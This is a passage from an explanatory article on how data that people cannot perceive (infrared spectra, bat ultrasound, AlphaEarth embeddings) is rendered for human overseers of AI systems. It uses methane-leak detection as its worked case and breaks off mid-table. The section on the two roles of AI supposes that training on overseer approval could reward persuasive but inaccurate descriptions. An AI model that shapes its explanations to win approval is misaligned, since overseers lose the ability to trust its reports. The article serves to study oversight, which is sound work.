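# Showing human overseers data they cannot perceive: color, sound, maps and summaries of what AI systems detect

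## What an overseer sees in place of the data

Many AI systems work on measurements that people cannot perceive. Satellites record infrared light, microphones record the ultrasonic calls of bats, and trained models represent a patch of ground as a list of unlabeled numbers. A human overseer may still have to confirm, reject or stop what such a system does. The overseer works from a rendering, which translates the data into something a person can see, hear or read, such as a colored image, a sound, a chart of points or a paragraph of text.

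Scientists used renderings long before AI, but an AI system may now draw conclusions from parts of the data that the rendering leaves out. An overseer can then study an accurate rendering carefully and still approve a mistake, because the rendering doesn't show the evidence of the mistake. The likelihood of this depends on the rendering's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it shows the differences that matter in the data and no others.

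### The limits of sight and hearing

The human eye typically detects light with wavelengths from 380 to 700 nanometers (billionths of a meter), according to NASA's *Visible Light*. It measures that light coarsely. Color vision begins in three classes of cone cell, whose sensitivities peak at about 440, 545 and 565 nanometers in the figures of Webvision's *The Perception of Color*, and each cone passes on a single number. Heeger, in *Perception Lecture Notes*, gives the rule for that number: multiply the energy of the light at each wavelength by the cone's sensitivity there, then add up the products. In symbols, a cone with sensitivity s(λ) responds to light with energy E(λ) by

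r = Σ s(λ) · E(λ),

where the sum runs over all wavelengths λ. However complicated the spectrum, the eye reduces it to three such sums, and two lights with the same three sums look the same in the same surroundings.

Nineteenth-century scientists inferred the three receptors from a simple experiment. A viewer looked through a hole at two chambers side by side, one lit by a test light and the other by a mixture of three primary lights, and adjusted the primaries with three knobs until the chambers matched. Viewers could match almost any test light, even though the mixture typically had a different spectrum. Vision scientists call lights that look the same but have different spectra metamers. Color television depends on them because a screen can match the look of sunlight with only red, green and blue, though an instrument that measures energy at each wavelength can easily distinguish the two.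 Some overseers can distinguish fewer colors than others. According to Webvision, about 8% of males and 0.5% of females have inherited color vision deficiency, and some of these people have only two kinds of cone.

EMIT is an imaging spectrometer on the International Space Station. NASA's *EMIT Spectral Bands* lists 285 spectral bands (narrow ranges of wavelength that the sensor measures separately) between 381 and 2493 nanometers. If the bands are evenly spaced, only about 43 of them fall within human vision, and the rest are infrared. The infrared bands can be shown in visible colors, but a color screen has only three channels. If a picture mixes each pixel's 285 values into red, green and blue by fixed weights, the spectrum can change in at least 282 independent ways without changing what appears on the screen.

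People can hear sounds from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz, though *The Audible Spectrum* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) puts the upper limit for average adults closer to 15–17 kHz. Some bats hear tones as high as 200 kHz. A bat call at 50 kHz is two and a half times the highest frequency a young person can hear and about three times the limit for many adults, so playing it louder does not make it audible.

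Position can show an overseer two dimensions on a flat screen and three in a physical model or a headset, but many trained models represent their inputs in far more. An embedding is the list of numbers by which such a model represents one input. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, uses 64 numbers for each ten-meter square of land. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) lists their sources as optical images, radar, laser measurements, climate records, gravity data and text from Wikipedia. *Subsurface Property Mapping using Google AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) states that each number is an abstract coordinate, not a physical spectral band. Plotting every pair of the 64 numbers would take 2,016 charts, and a pattern that involves three or more numbers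 at once might not show in any of them.

### From sensor to decision

Data pass through a sensor, some preparation, the AI system and rendering before an overseer judges them. Information can be lost at every stage, including the overseer's own judgment. Rescaling happens mostly in preparation and rendering, and details that were not in the data come mainly from trained models.

The sensor misses whatever lies outside its range and blurs detail finer than its resolution. EMIT records nothing beyond 2493 nanometers, and each of its pixels covers 60 meters of ground. A digital recorder can capture only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a bat recorder that takes 250,000 samples a second stops at 125 kHz.

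Data preparation gets too little attention because it happens before either the AI system or the overseer receives anything. Eversteijn, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of interpulse-interval variation on deep-learning classification of bat vocalizations*, trained two neural networks to name bat species from two-second recordings. One network accepts audio at 32,000 samples a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 16 kHz. Simply converting the recordings to that rate would have deleted the calls, which span roughly 20–120 kHz. The team preserved them by first slowing the recordings tenfold, which lowered the calls to 2–12 kHz and stretched two seconds to twenty.

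For the other network, the team turned each recording into a spectrogram, an image with time along one side and frequency along the other. The analysis produced 1,025 frequency steps, but the team then shrank the image to a height of 128 pixels, so each row spans about 1 kHz. That is sizable compared with the gap of about 10 kHz between the calls of two common species of pipistrelle, a small European bat. The pipeline for another bat classifier, described in *Unlabeled Echoes* (2026), also filters out low frequencies and converts loudness to decibels, a logarithmic scale on which equal ratios become equal steps.

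Rescaling can also go unnoticed. Some recordings in the collection that Eversteijn and colleagues used had already been time-expanded (slowed down) before the team received them. A 50 kHz call slowed tenfold appears at 5 kHz in the file. Someone who read frequencies directly from a slowed file would get them all wrong by the same factor, and the picture would look normal. The team excluded recordings with sampling rates below 100 kHz, after inspection indicated that those above the threshold were generally at their original speed.

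Preparing satellite data often means choosing which bands to keep. The data set behind *Methane Detection On Board Satellites from Unorthorectified Imagery* (2026) keeps 86 of EMIT's 285 bands, mostly those where methane absorbs light. This is sensible for finding methane, but it means the other 199 bands can't be used to correct the detector's errors.

The analysis itself usually discards the most information. A species classifier turns thousands of sound samples into a name and perhaps a probability. *Analysis of Local Methane Emissions Using Near-Simultaneous Multi-Satellite Observations* (2025) describes EMIT's methane product, which reduces each pixel's spectrum to one number for excess methane and leaves out pixels affected by cloud, water or bright gas flares. A blank pixel marks a missing measurement, so an overseer who reads it as clean air is mistaken. Trained models can also add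 information. AlphaEarth can produce an embedding for a period with no sensor observations by interpolating between observations or extrapolating beyond them. That embedding has 64 numbers like any other, so an overseer can't tell from its format that the model filled a gap.

Overseers rarely examine everything that is rendered for them, so what they see also depends on the choice of what to examine. In *Year-Round Bat Activity and Species Richness Near Temporary Ponds*, a field survey in Greece, software named the species in each recording and gave a probability that the name was right. Three of the ecologists then confirmed a number of the identifications by hand. They also checked all the files that the software had marked as empty, looking for quiet calls, and all the files with species names that it often got wrong. Checking only the files with a detection would have revealed false alarms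 (reports of something absent) but few of the misses (failures to report something present).

### Four kinds of rendering

**False color** is displayed color that stands for something other than the color an eye would see. NASA Earth Observatory uses the term more narrowly, for images that show at least one non-visible wavelength as red, green or blue. Muddy water blends with brown land in a natural-color photograph, so NASA Earth Observatory's *How to Interpret Common False Color Images* recommends combining shortwave infrared, near infrared and green light to show floods. The colors need not have any physical meaning. Brown and colleagues illustrate AlphaEarth with a picture of Oaxaca, Mexico, that plots arbitrary axes of the embedding. The boundaries in it can be informative, but no legend could match its colors to temperature or vegetation.

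**Sonification** is the use of non-speech sound to convey data. A Geiger counter, for example, clicks faster as radiation rises. *Theory of Sonification* (Walker and Nees, 2011) quotes a long-standing definition in which relations in the data are turned into relations that a listener perceives in the sound. It also quotes a stricter definition, which requires the transformation to be systematic, objective and reproducible. An overseer has good reason to prefer the stricter one, because a sound is useless as evidence if it can change when the data haven't.

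**Projection** places many-dimensional data points in two or three dimensions. For example, three fields might have embeddings of three numbers each: A is (1, 1, 0), B is (1, 1, 9) and C is (2, 1, 0). A flat map that uses the first two numbers puts A and B on the same spot and C one unit away. In the full data, B is nine times as far from A as C is. Practical methods choose their two dimensions much more carefully, but no flat map can preserve every distance in data that really vary in 64 directions.

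**A written summary** puts the data into words, such as "warm, flat and sparsely vegetated." According to *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026), research by Rahman has linked individual AlphaEarth numbers to temperature, vegetation, water and terrain, and language models can use these links to write descriptions of the land. Anyone can understand such descriptions, which is their main advantage over a false-color image, but they don't show how strongly the numbers supported each word unless the author includes that.

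### Two roles for AI

The AI in these examples does two different jobs. The software in the pond survey was the system being overseen. It named the species, and the ecologists decided whether to accept the name. A language model that describes land from an embedding produces a rendering. It may make no decision itself, but it determines what someone else will know when they make one.

Separating the display of data from its interpretation gives the overseer some protection against mistakes in the interpretation. Suppose software assigns a bat call to the wrong species. An ordinary spectrogram comes from a fixed formula applied to the recording, so the wrong name doesn't affect it. The ecologist still sees the call at its true frequency and can dispute the identification.

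The same system may both interpret the data and describe it to the overseer. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) studies agents (language models with access to tools) that retrieve AlphaEarth embeddings and reason over them in several steps. If such an agent misreads an embedding, the error can shape both its conclusion and the description of the land it gives in support. The two will then agree, but their agreement is not evidence that either is right. A fluent explanation may make the error harder to notice, because it removes the mismatch that would have prompted a question. Developers could unintentionally strengthen this effect in training. If they reward a system when overseers approve its conclusions, they also reward descriptions that win approval, whether or not those descriptions are accurate.

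Using a separate model to write the description does not guarantee independence either, because two models that start from the same 64 numbers both lack whatever those numbers leave out. A rendering made directly from the sensor data by a fixed rule is a better cross-check, though errors in the sensor data still carry over.

### Checking without the original

The owner of a garden can check a photograph of it by walking outside, but an overseer cannot check a rendering of infrared or ultrasonic data by perceiving the data directly. If the rendering loses a difference in the data, the overseer cannot recover it by studying the rendering, just as a person cannot distinguish two metamers (lights with different spectra that look the same color) by looking longer.

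Reading the raw numbers instead is only of limited help. EMIT's swath is 75 kilometers wide, so a single row of its pixels contains about 1,250 spectra, or more than 350,000 values. Reading them at one value a second would take about four days without a break. A table of numbers is also a rendering of the data, and people are poor at seeing shapes in it.

Expert labels do not fully avoid the problem. London Bat Group's *Echolocation and bat detectors* gives the best listening frequencies as 45 kHz for the common pipistrelle bat and 55 kHz for the soprano pipistrelle, so a call at 50 kHz falls between the two. *Spatial patterns of bat diversity overlap with woodpecker abundance*, a survey that sorted calls by frequency, assigned those from 50 to 58 kHz to the soprano. But Gascoyne and Lomas (2025), in *First-of-its-kind AI model for bioacoustic detection*, follow field guides that leave calls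 between 49 and 51 kHz unidentified.

The disagreement affected how accurate Gascoyne and Lomas's classifier appeared to be. They tested it on 8,476 single calls that commercial software and experts had already labeled, and 3,677 of these lay in the disputed range. Accuracy was 72% with the disputed calls and 80% without them. They then examined the remaining errors and concluded that in most cases the classifier was right and the label was wrong. They may well be correct, and they found support in the longer recordings the calls came from. But they were judging their own classifier, using plots of the same sounds. Recordings of bats whose species had been identified by other means would be stronger evidence.

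Nobody can compare a rendering with the original by eye or ear, so trust in it has to come from tests. Many bat workers, for example, listen through a heterodyne detector, which makes ultrasound audible by outputting the difference between the incoming frequency and the frequency set on its dial. With the dial at 50 kHz, steady tones at 45 kHz and 55 kHz both come out at 5 kHz, and no listener can tell which is which. They can find out with a simple test, turning the dial to 45 kHz. The lower tone's output then falls toward silence, while the higher tone's output rises to 10 kHz.

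## Deciding what the overseer must be able to tell apart

A bat detector that makes two species sound alike is good enough for a builder who only needs to know whether any bats live in an attic, but it could ruin a survey that counts the species separately. The differences an overseer needs to perceive depend on the decision they have to make, so a designer should write down that decision before choosing colors, sounds or words.

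### The decision, the states and the costs

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what a decision problem must contain. The problem needs the possible states of the world and the probability of each before any evidence arrives. It needs a signal, such as a chart or a model's prediction, that is statistically related to the state. It also needs the available actions and a scoring rule that gives the value of each action in each state. In the paper's example, a traveler sees a flight's details and a model's prediction, then decides whether to book. The state is whether the flight will be late, and booking a late flight gets the heaviest penalty.

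The best action is the one with the highest expected score, given the signal. For an overseer who can either raise an alarm or stay silent, this comes down to a threshold. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm then costs (1 − p)F on average and staying silent costs pM, so the overseer should raise it when

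p > F / (F + M).

The probability of a fault at which an overseer should act is 1/21, or about 5%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 95% if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss. Two overseers could look at the same picture, agree that a fault is 30% likely, and rightly do opposite things because their mistakes would have different consequences.

Researchers often leave this information out. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's judgment. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best response. Participants in the other 29 had to guess what counted as a good decision, so some of their apparent errors may have been sensible answers to a different problem. Overseers at work also have to guess if nobody tells them how serious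 each kind of mistake is.

An overseer can't assume that nothing outside the list of states can happen, so a practical list should include "something else", along with an action for that case, such as asking a specialist. Decision theory does make that assumption, and treats the states as a list of "known unknowns", as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) puts it.

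### When a change in the data should show

The decision determines which differences matter. Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, provide a way to work out whether a rendering shows them. They compare a change in the data with the change it causes in the picture, using the equation

v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁.

The small circle means "after", so each side reads from right to left.

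- α is a change to the data.
- r₁ and r₂ are two ways of storing data in a computer, such as two orderings of the same list.
- v is the method that turns the stored data into a picture.
- ω is a change to the picture.

The left side of the equation applies a change α to the data, then stores and draws the result. The right side stores and draws the original data, then applies a change ω to the picture. A designer picks an α that matters and finds the ω that makes the two sides equal. In a good rendering, a viewer who sees ω in the picture would naturally read it as α in the data.

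For example, α might swap every height above sea level with the equal depth below it. On a color scale from blue through gray to yellow, the matching ω swaps blue and yellow. These colors are opposites in human color vision, so a viewer can see that land and sea have been swapped. On a scale that runs through many unrelated hues, the same α rearranges the colors in a way that nobody could interpret.

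Kindlmann and Scheidegger derive three principles from the equation. Representation invariance requires the picture to stay the same when the data do (if α changes nothing, ω changes nothing). A hallucinator is an arbitrary choice that breaks this rule. Their example is a map that shows taxi pick-ups and drop-offs as dots in two colors. Where dots overlap, the last ones drawn cover the others, so reordering the data changes which color dominates. They suggest extending the principle to random seeds and other settings.

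Unambiguous data depiction is the converse, and requires that if the picture stays the same, so do the data. It rules out confusers, which are changes in the data that leave the picture unchanged. In symbols, α is a confuser if v ∘ r ∘ α = v ∘ r. Diffusion scans can trace nerve fibers, and a standard color scheme for them sets red, green and blue to the absolute values of a direction's three coordinates. The directions (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) lie along the same line, so they should share a color. But (1, 1, −1) also gets that color, even though it lies along a different line.

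Visual-data correspondence means that when both the data and the picture change, the two changes should match in meaning and importance. If an important change in the data produces an unreadable change in the picture, as with the many-hued elevation map, the picture has a jumbler. If an obvious change in the picture corresponds to nothing important or sensible in the data, the picture has a misleader. A map that shows low, medium and high unemployment in three unrelated hues has a misleader, because swapping two of the hues gives an equally plausible picture even though the levels have a fixed order.

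Fixing one failure can cause another. A parallel coordinates chart draws each record as a line across several vertical axes. If two records have the same value on one axis, their lines meet there and a viewer can't tell which line is which afterward. Giving each record its own color removes this confuser, but if the colors depend on the order of the list, that order becomes a hallucinator, because reordering the list changes the chart even though the data are the same.

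Some confusers are deliberate. For example, researchers who study where a flow comes to rest may want a picture that ignores its speed everywhere else. The principles don't determine which differences to drop, because that depends on what the picture is for.

The equation is also too strict if taken literally, because it would count one altered pixel as a visible change, and a difference too faint to notice doesn't help an overseer. Kindlmann and Scheidegger suggest adding a step after v, on both sides of the equation, that keeps only what the viewer can perceive. For a color-deficient viewer, this step would merge the colors that person can't tell apart.

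### Charts that look right and aren't

A viewer may have no hint that any of these failures has occurred. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) uses the word "mirage" for a picture that seems, on a quick reading, to support a message that a closer look at the picture, the data or the analysis would cast serious doubt on. In one example, a chart of world energy use shows a sharp fall in 2012 if the countries' figures are added up, but a sharp rise if they are averaged. Neither change was real, because most countries had no figure for 2012, and those that did were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than others every year.

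McNutt and colleagues then adapted a method called metamorphic testing from software engineering. It suits renderings of imperceptible data because it doesn't require anyone to know what the correct picture looks like. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks whether the output behaves as predicted. They built four tests:

- Shuffle the order of the records. The picture should stay the same.
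- Draw new samples at random from the records behind each bar of a bar chart. The order of the bars by height should usually survive.
- Cut every bar's records down to the number behind the smallest bar. The order should again survive.
- Reassign values to categories at random. Here a chart that barely changes is the warning sign, because it suggests that the original pattern was weak.

They tried the last three tests on 600 simulated data sets, each drawn as a two-bar chart, varying the difference between the groups, the number of records, the outliers and the spread. The tests generally reacted more strongly as the problems became more severe. This is decent evidence that the tests respond to known faults in very simple charts, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they would catch in real work or whether a warning would improve anyone's decision.

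Some chart software prevents certain errors. *Semantic Validity vs. Graphical Arrangement in Visualization Grammars* (Huang and Kay, 2026) distinguishes systems that check whether a picture makes sense for its data from systems that leave this to the user. Without such a check, a user can stack averages. Two groups that average 40 and 60 then form a bar 100 high, and that height doesn't represent any average.

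Whoever makes the rendering should apply all of these safeguards. McNutt and colleagues' tests need the data and the chart's specification, and *MisVisFix* (2025) notes that earlier automatic chart checkers need the underlying code. An overseer who receives only a finished image can't run either.

### Why some differences always vanish

In *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations*, Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale (2025) examined 425 examples of charts from research papers. They found confusers in 307 of them, jumblers in 73, hallucinators in 30 and misleaders in 14. Confusers usually occurred because the chart left out a variable. They chose the examples for variety, so the counts don't show how common each failure is in general.

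A color picture of EMIT's 285 bands leaves out far more, and linear algebra shows where the figure of 282 invisible changes comes from. Let f be the list of a pixel's 285 values and let W be a table of weights with 285 rows and three columns, one for each color channel. The displayed color is

c = Wᵀf,

which is the same multiply-and-add rule that a cone in the eye follows. Now change the spectrum by d, another list of 285 numbers. The color stays the same exactly when Wᵀd = 0. That is three equations in 285 unknowns. Each independent equation removes one dimension of freedom, which leaves 285 − 3 = 282 dimensions of invisible change.

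Better weights can change which differences vanish, but they can't reduce this number. A more complicated formula doesn't avoid the problem either, because no continuous rule can give every point in a 285-dimensional space its own color. Adding a second picture with different weights lowers the number only to 279, and reaching zero would take 95 pictures in total.

A simplified eye shows how two different spectra can look identical. Suppose light has only four wavelength bands, and the eye's red channel adds bands 1 and 2, its green channel adds bands 2 and 3, and its blue channel adds bands 3 and 4. The channels overlap, as the sensitivities of human cones do.

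| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Spectrum B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Spectrum A is flat and B zigzags, but both appear as the same gray. With four bands and only three channels, one dimension is invisible. Here it is the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), and B is A plus three times that pattern. If A and B are fabrics and a new lamp doubles the light in band 1, the red channel becomes 15 for A and 18 for B, and they no longer match. In *Digital Color Imaging*, Sharma and Trussell mention this familiar problem of fabrics that match under one light but not another. A designer working with recorded data can make A and B distinguishable in the same way by giving band 1 more weight.

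Sharma and Trussell also give a formula that separates any spectrum into a part that determines its color and a part that has no effect on it:

f = Pf + (I − P)f, where P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

Here I is the identity, which leaves a spectrum unchanged. For spectrum B, the visible part Pf is (5, 5, 5, 5) and the invisible part is (3, −3, 3, −3). A designer can apply P to a difference that matters, such as the mark that a gas leaves on a spectrum, to see how much of it is visible. None of the difference between A and B is visible.

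The figure of 282 overstates the problem. Light energy can't be negative, so adding more than five times the zigzag to A would give an impossible spectrum. Sharma and Trussell note that one sample every 10 nanometers is accurate enough for most color spectra. This suggests that neighboring bands tend to rise and fall together, and that many of the invisible changes would therefore rarely occur.

But the differences that overseers need a spectral sensor to detect are the ones most likely to vanish from an ordinary picture. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (2024) notes that people usually turn to spectral imaging when two materials are too similar in ordinary color to tell apart. Kindlmann and Scheidegger describe letting a user "choose their confuser", which means choosing what a picture hides. Mehta and colleagues go further and advise users to "tune your confuser", adjusting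 what is hidden until it suits the task.

### How rarity changes the task

Suppose an AI system searches 100,000 satellite scenes for gas leaks, and 500 of the scenes contain one. It finds 90% of the leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other scenes.

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |
| No alert | 50 | 98,505 | 98,555 |

The system's alerts are false 69% of the time because scenes without a leak outnumber scenes with one by 199 to 1. At that ratio, even a small error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. McNutt and colleagues list ignorance of such base rates as a cause of mirages.

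An overseer who reviews alerts hardly ever sees an ordinary empty scene. They see 450 leaks and 995 scenes that resembled a leak closely enough to trigger a false alert. The rendering therefore has to help them tell these two groups apart, and a picture in which leaks stand out from ordinary ground could be useless for that. If the picture only displays the system's own score for each pixel, the false alerts will probably look like leaks to the overseer too.

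The costs determine which conclusion the rendering must be able to support. If a missed leak costs 20 times as much as a wasted inspection, the overseer should order an inspection whenever the chance of a leak is above about 5%. Every alert starts with a 31% chance of being a leak, so an overseer with no picture should order an inspection every time. The rendering is useful only if it can justify dismissing some alerts. To do that, it must show something at least nine times as common among false alerts as among leaks. If a wasted inspection instead costs 20 times as much as a missed leak, the overseer should dismiss every alert unless the picture shows something at least 44 times as common among leaks as among false alerts.

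An overseer who seems competent can also make things worse. Suppose an overseer correctly dismisses 80% of the false alerts, which saves 796 inspections, and correctly recognizes 90% of the leaks. The other 10% are 45 real leaks, and missing each one costs as much as 20 inspections, so the total loss equals 900 inspections. Inspecting every alert without review would have been cheaper. To break even, this overseer would have to recognize a little over 91% of the leaks, and a trial with real people can test whether overseers reach that figure.

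No picture of the alerts can show the 50 leaks that the system missed. They are spread over 98,555 other scenes, so someone who examined 2,000 of those at random would expect to find about one.

### A specification for an invented case

Suppose a pipeline company uses this system. For each alert, an overseer can send a crew, dismiss the alert or refer it to a specialist. If a dismissed leak costs 20 times as much as an unnecessary trip, the overseer should dismiss an alert only when the chance of a leak is less than about 5%. The alert could be caused by a leak from the company's pipe, gas from somewhere else, ground that produces a sensor reading like that of gas, faulty data, or something else.

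These differences must show:

- gas in the air, as opposed to ground that absorbs light at the same wavelengths
- a plume that starts at the pipe, as opposed to one that drifts across it
- clean air, as opposed to a missing measurement
- the smallest leak worth a trip, as opposed to no leak

These may vanish:

- the type of crop, the color of the soil and the season
- overall brightness due to the height of the sun
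- the difference between a large leak and a very large one

The order in which the software processes scenes, its random seeds and the position of image borders must not affect the picture.

What the overseer must be able to tell apart depends on the decision as much as on the data. If a company had only one crew and several leaks on the same day, the overseer would have to choose where to send the crew first, and so would need to tell a large leak from a very large one.

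## Turning many bands into one picture

A designer has to decide which numbers the colors will represent before choosing the colors. This decision strongly affects what viewers can see. For example, the picture that shows methane best shows little else. Analysts at NASA and the United Nations already use such pictures to find gas leaks, and there are records of what they confirmed and missed.

### Three bands, a ratio or a computed quantity

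The simplest method assigns one band to each of a screen's red, green and blue channels. EMIT's 285 bands allow 22,906,020 such assignments, and each shows three measured values per pixel and drops the other 282. This works well for floodwater, which fills whole pixels and changes their brightness a lot. Methane is hard to see this way because its effect on the light is usually much smaller than the difference between surfaces such as a bright roof and a dark field. This is true even in the bands where methane absorbs light, weakly between 1650 and 1700 nanometers and more strongly between 2100 and 2440.

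Dividing one band by another removes much of this problem. Suppose methane absorbs light in one band but not in its neighbor. Pale sand sends the sensor 100 units of light in both bands, and dark soil sends 40 in both, so the ratio is 1 for each and the difference in brightness disappears. If methane then absorbs 5% of the light in the first band, the values there drop to 95 and 38, and the ratio becomes 0.95 over both surfaces. *Fast and Accurate Retrieval of Methane Concentration from Imaging Spectrometer Data* (Foote, Dennison and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier plume searches that used band ratios. But a ratio uses only two bands, so any material that reflects 5% less light in the first band than in the second will look like methane.

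The remaining option is to combine many bands into an estimate of what the overseer is looking for. The usual method for methane is the matched filter.

### How the matched filter works

A matched filter compares each pixel with the background and estimates how much extra methane would best explain the difference. Foote and colleagues give the formula

α̂ = (L − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ t / (tᵀ C⁻¹ t).

- L is the pixel's spectrum, a list of the light measured in each band.
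- μ is the average spectrum of the background.
- t is the target spectrum, the change that one unit of extra methane would make to μ in each band.
- C is the covariance matrix of the background, which records how much each band varies and which bands rise and fall together.
- α̂ is the estimated amount of extra methane.

Subtracting μ leaves whatever is unusual about the pixel. C⁻¹ then reduces the weight of differences that are common in the background, and t picks out the part that resembles methane. The denominator scales the result so that a spectrum of exactly μ + 3t gets a value of 3.

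For example, suppose there are two bands, each with a background average of 100 and the same variance, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. One unit of methane lowers the second band by 1 and leaves the first alone. The formula then reduces to

α̂ = 0.9d₁ − d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are the pixel's differences from the average. A patch of dark soil at (90, 90) gets a value of only 1, because the two bands often fall together. A pixel at (100, 90) gets a value of 10.

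The results are in parts per million times meters (ppm·m). A value of 500 could mean 500 extra parts per million along one meter of the light's path or one extra part per million along 500 meters, and the picture can't show which.

The formula also contains two simplifications that affect what an overseer sees. It treats absorption as proportional to the amount of gas, but each additional unit of gas absorbs a little less light than the one before, so the formula tends to underestimate very dense plumes. It also uses a target spectrum based on average ground. Over ground half as bright as the average, the same gas absorbs half as much light, so without a correction for brightness the filter's estimate is only about half the true amount. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (Bue, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a plume that drifts across a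 dark river can appear cut in two.

A pixel's value also depends on other pixels, because μ and C come from the scene. Cropping the scene differently can therefore change a pixel's estimate even if its spectrum stays the same. Bue and colleagues list short flight lines, which provide few background pixels, among the causes of false readings. A designer who requires that image borders not affect the picture, as in the invented pipeline case, would need to test for this.

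### Surfaces that look like methane

For a fixed background, the matched filter is a weighted sum of the bands. When it uses all 285 bands, a spectrum can change in 284 independent ways without changing the filter's output, compared with 282 for a three-channel picture. Some surfaces, including roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes, differ from their surroundings in ways that produce the same output as methane.

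Such surfaces are common compared with real plumes. Bue and colleagues estimate that 1–5% of the pixels in a typical filter image have falsely high readings. Real plumes made up less than 1% of the pixels in airborne surveys that repeatedly visited known sources.

A color photograph helps identify some of these false readings. If a bright streak in the filter image follows a road in the photograph, the road probably caused it. Other false readings, such as stripes along the direction of flight, come from the sensor or the calculation and usually match nothing on the ground. If the photograph shows no road under such a stripe, the overseer could mistake the stripe for gas.

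Bue and colleagues found that even experts sometimes struggle to tell false readings from plumes. In two examples, four experts agreed that the gas was real but drew its edges in different places. TROPOMI, a coarser sensor with pixels several kilometers wide, has similar problems. *Explainable Comparison of Feature-Based and Deep Learning Models for TROPOMI Methane Plume* (Kurchaba and Schuit, 2026) lists coastlines, changes in elevation and airborne particles among the causes of false plumes. Two experts independently check each TROPOMI detection before it appears on a public European map.

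### The United Nations alert system

The United Nations Environment Programme runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which tells companies and governments about leaks that satellites have detected. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI proposes candidate plumes for the system and human analysts confirm them. The AI averages the outputs of five neural networks. Each network receives a filter image and an ordinary color image, and marks the pixels that seem to belong to a plume. An analyst accepts or redraws the outlines of the real plumes, then deletes the rest with one click. The accepted plumes go through another internal review before anyone sends a notification.

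The table gives the results of eleven months of use with EMIT and two European satellites.

| | EMIT | EnMAP | PRISMA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes processed | 15,968 | 7,478 | 1,578 | 25,024 |
| AI detections that analysts verified | 1,990 | 659 | 202 | 2,851 |
| Plumes that only analysts found | 707 | 248 | 121 | 1,076 |
| AI detections that analysts rejected | 12,469 | 14,066 | 2,203 | 28,738 |
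| Plumes reported to those responsible | 642 | 120 | 72 | 834 |

Analysts did much more than approve the software's detections. They rejected about ten for each one they verified, and they found 27% of the known plumes without help from the AI. Another 112,778 detections were still waiting for review. The table can't show how many plumes both the AI and the analysts missed, and "verified" means that analysts found the evidence on their screens convincing, usually without anyone visiting the site.

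That evidence included much more than the filter image:

- an ordinary color picture of the ground
- the AI's outline of the suspected plume
- the location and earlier satellite images of it
- the wind direction
- maps of oil and gas sites and other relevant facilities
- squares marking places with previously verified plumes

Wind is a useful check because gas should drift downwind, while a road's direction is unrelated to the wind. The facility maps and squares show where leaks are likely, but they could also lead an analyst to accept a doubtful plume in a familiar place. The developers did not give the networks location data for a similar reason. Location data improved the scores slightly in testing, but they worried that the networks would memorize old leak sites and do worse in new places.

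### Choosing between filter images

The developers also compared three versions of the filter. The standard one uses the formula above. Mag1c, which Foote and colleagues developed, corrects for ground brightness. It also assumes that most pixels contain no extra methane, which pushes weak readings to zero. The wide-window version uses bands well outside methane's main absorption range to model the background better.

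They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 200 full EMIT scenes that contained 311 known plumes. They also calculated an F1 score for how well the networks marked individual pixels in smaller images. F1 combines precision P (the share of marked pixels that are really plume) and recall R (the share of plume pixels that the network marks):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Filter image | F1 (out of 100) | Plumes found | False alarms |
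|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.9 | 203 | 6,677 |
| Mag1c | 43.6 | 137 | 5,789 |
| Wide-window | 63.1 | 213 | 3,565 |

These are averages for single networks. Combining the five wide-window networks reduced the false alarms to 1,501 while still finding 207 plumes.

Mag1c had the lowest F1 score, although earlier tests had suggested it was an improvement. Foote and colleagues had found that their changes reduced background noise by a factor of 2.64 on data from an aircraft, and reduced the error in estimated methane by 60.7%. The ranking also depended on the method used to detect plumes in the image. When the developers replaced the networks with a simple rule that marked everything above 500 ppm·m and cleaned up isolated pixels, Mag1c produced the fewest false alarms (41,903, compared with 79,273 for the wide-window filter and 110,383 for the standard filter), but it also found the fewest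 plumes.

All of these scores measure how well algorithms perform. The developers didn't compare analysts' decisions using the three kinds of image. An image that suits a neural network may not suit a person, who may be better at ignoring a road and worse at noticing a faint plume. United Nations analysts use the wide-window filter and NASA's use a version of the standard one, but the two groups also differ in training, tools and procedures, so comparing their results wouldn't show which filter works better for analysts.

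### What NASA's reviewers missed

To limit false alarms, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates EMIT, has three people review each plume before it enters the public catalog. The first searches the day's filter images and outlines anything that looks like a plume. The second compares these candidates with earlier images and background statistics, and the third makes the final decision.

Růžička and colleagues searched about 46,000 scenes from 2024 and 2025 for plumes that this process had missed. Their software used neural networks to outline possible plumes in the filter images, then tested whether the spectrum inside each outline matched methane. They manually inspected the 646 detections with the best matches.

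| Status before the study | Outcome | Detections |
|---|---|---|
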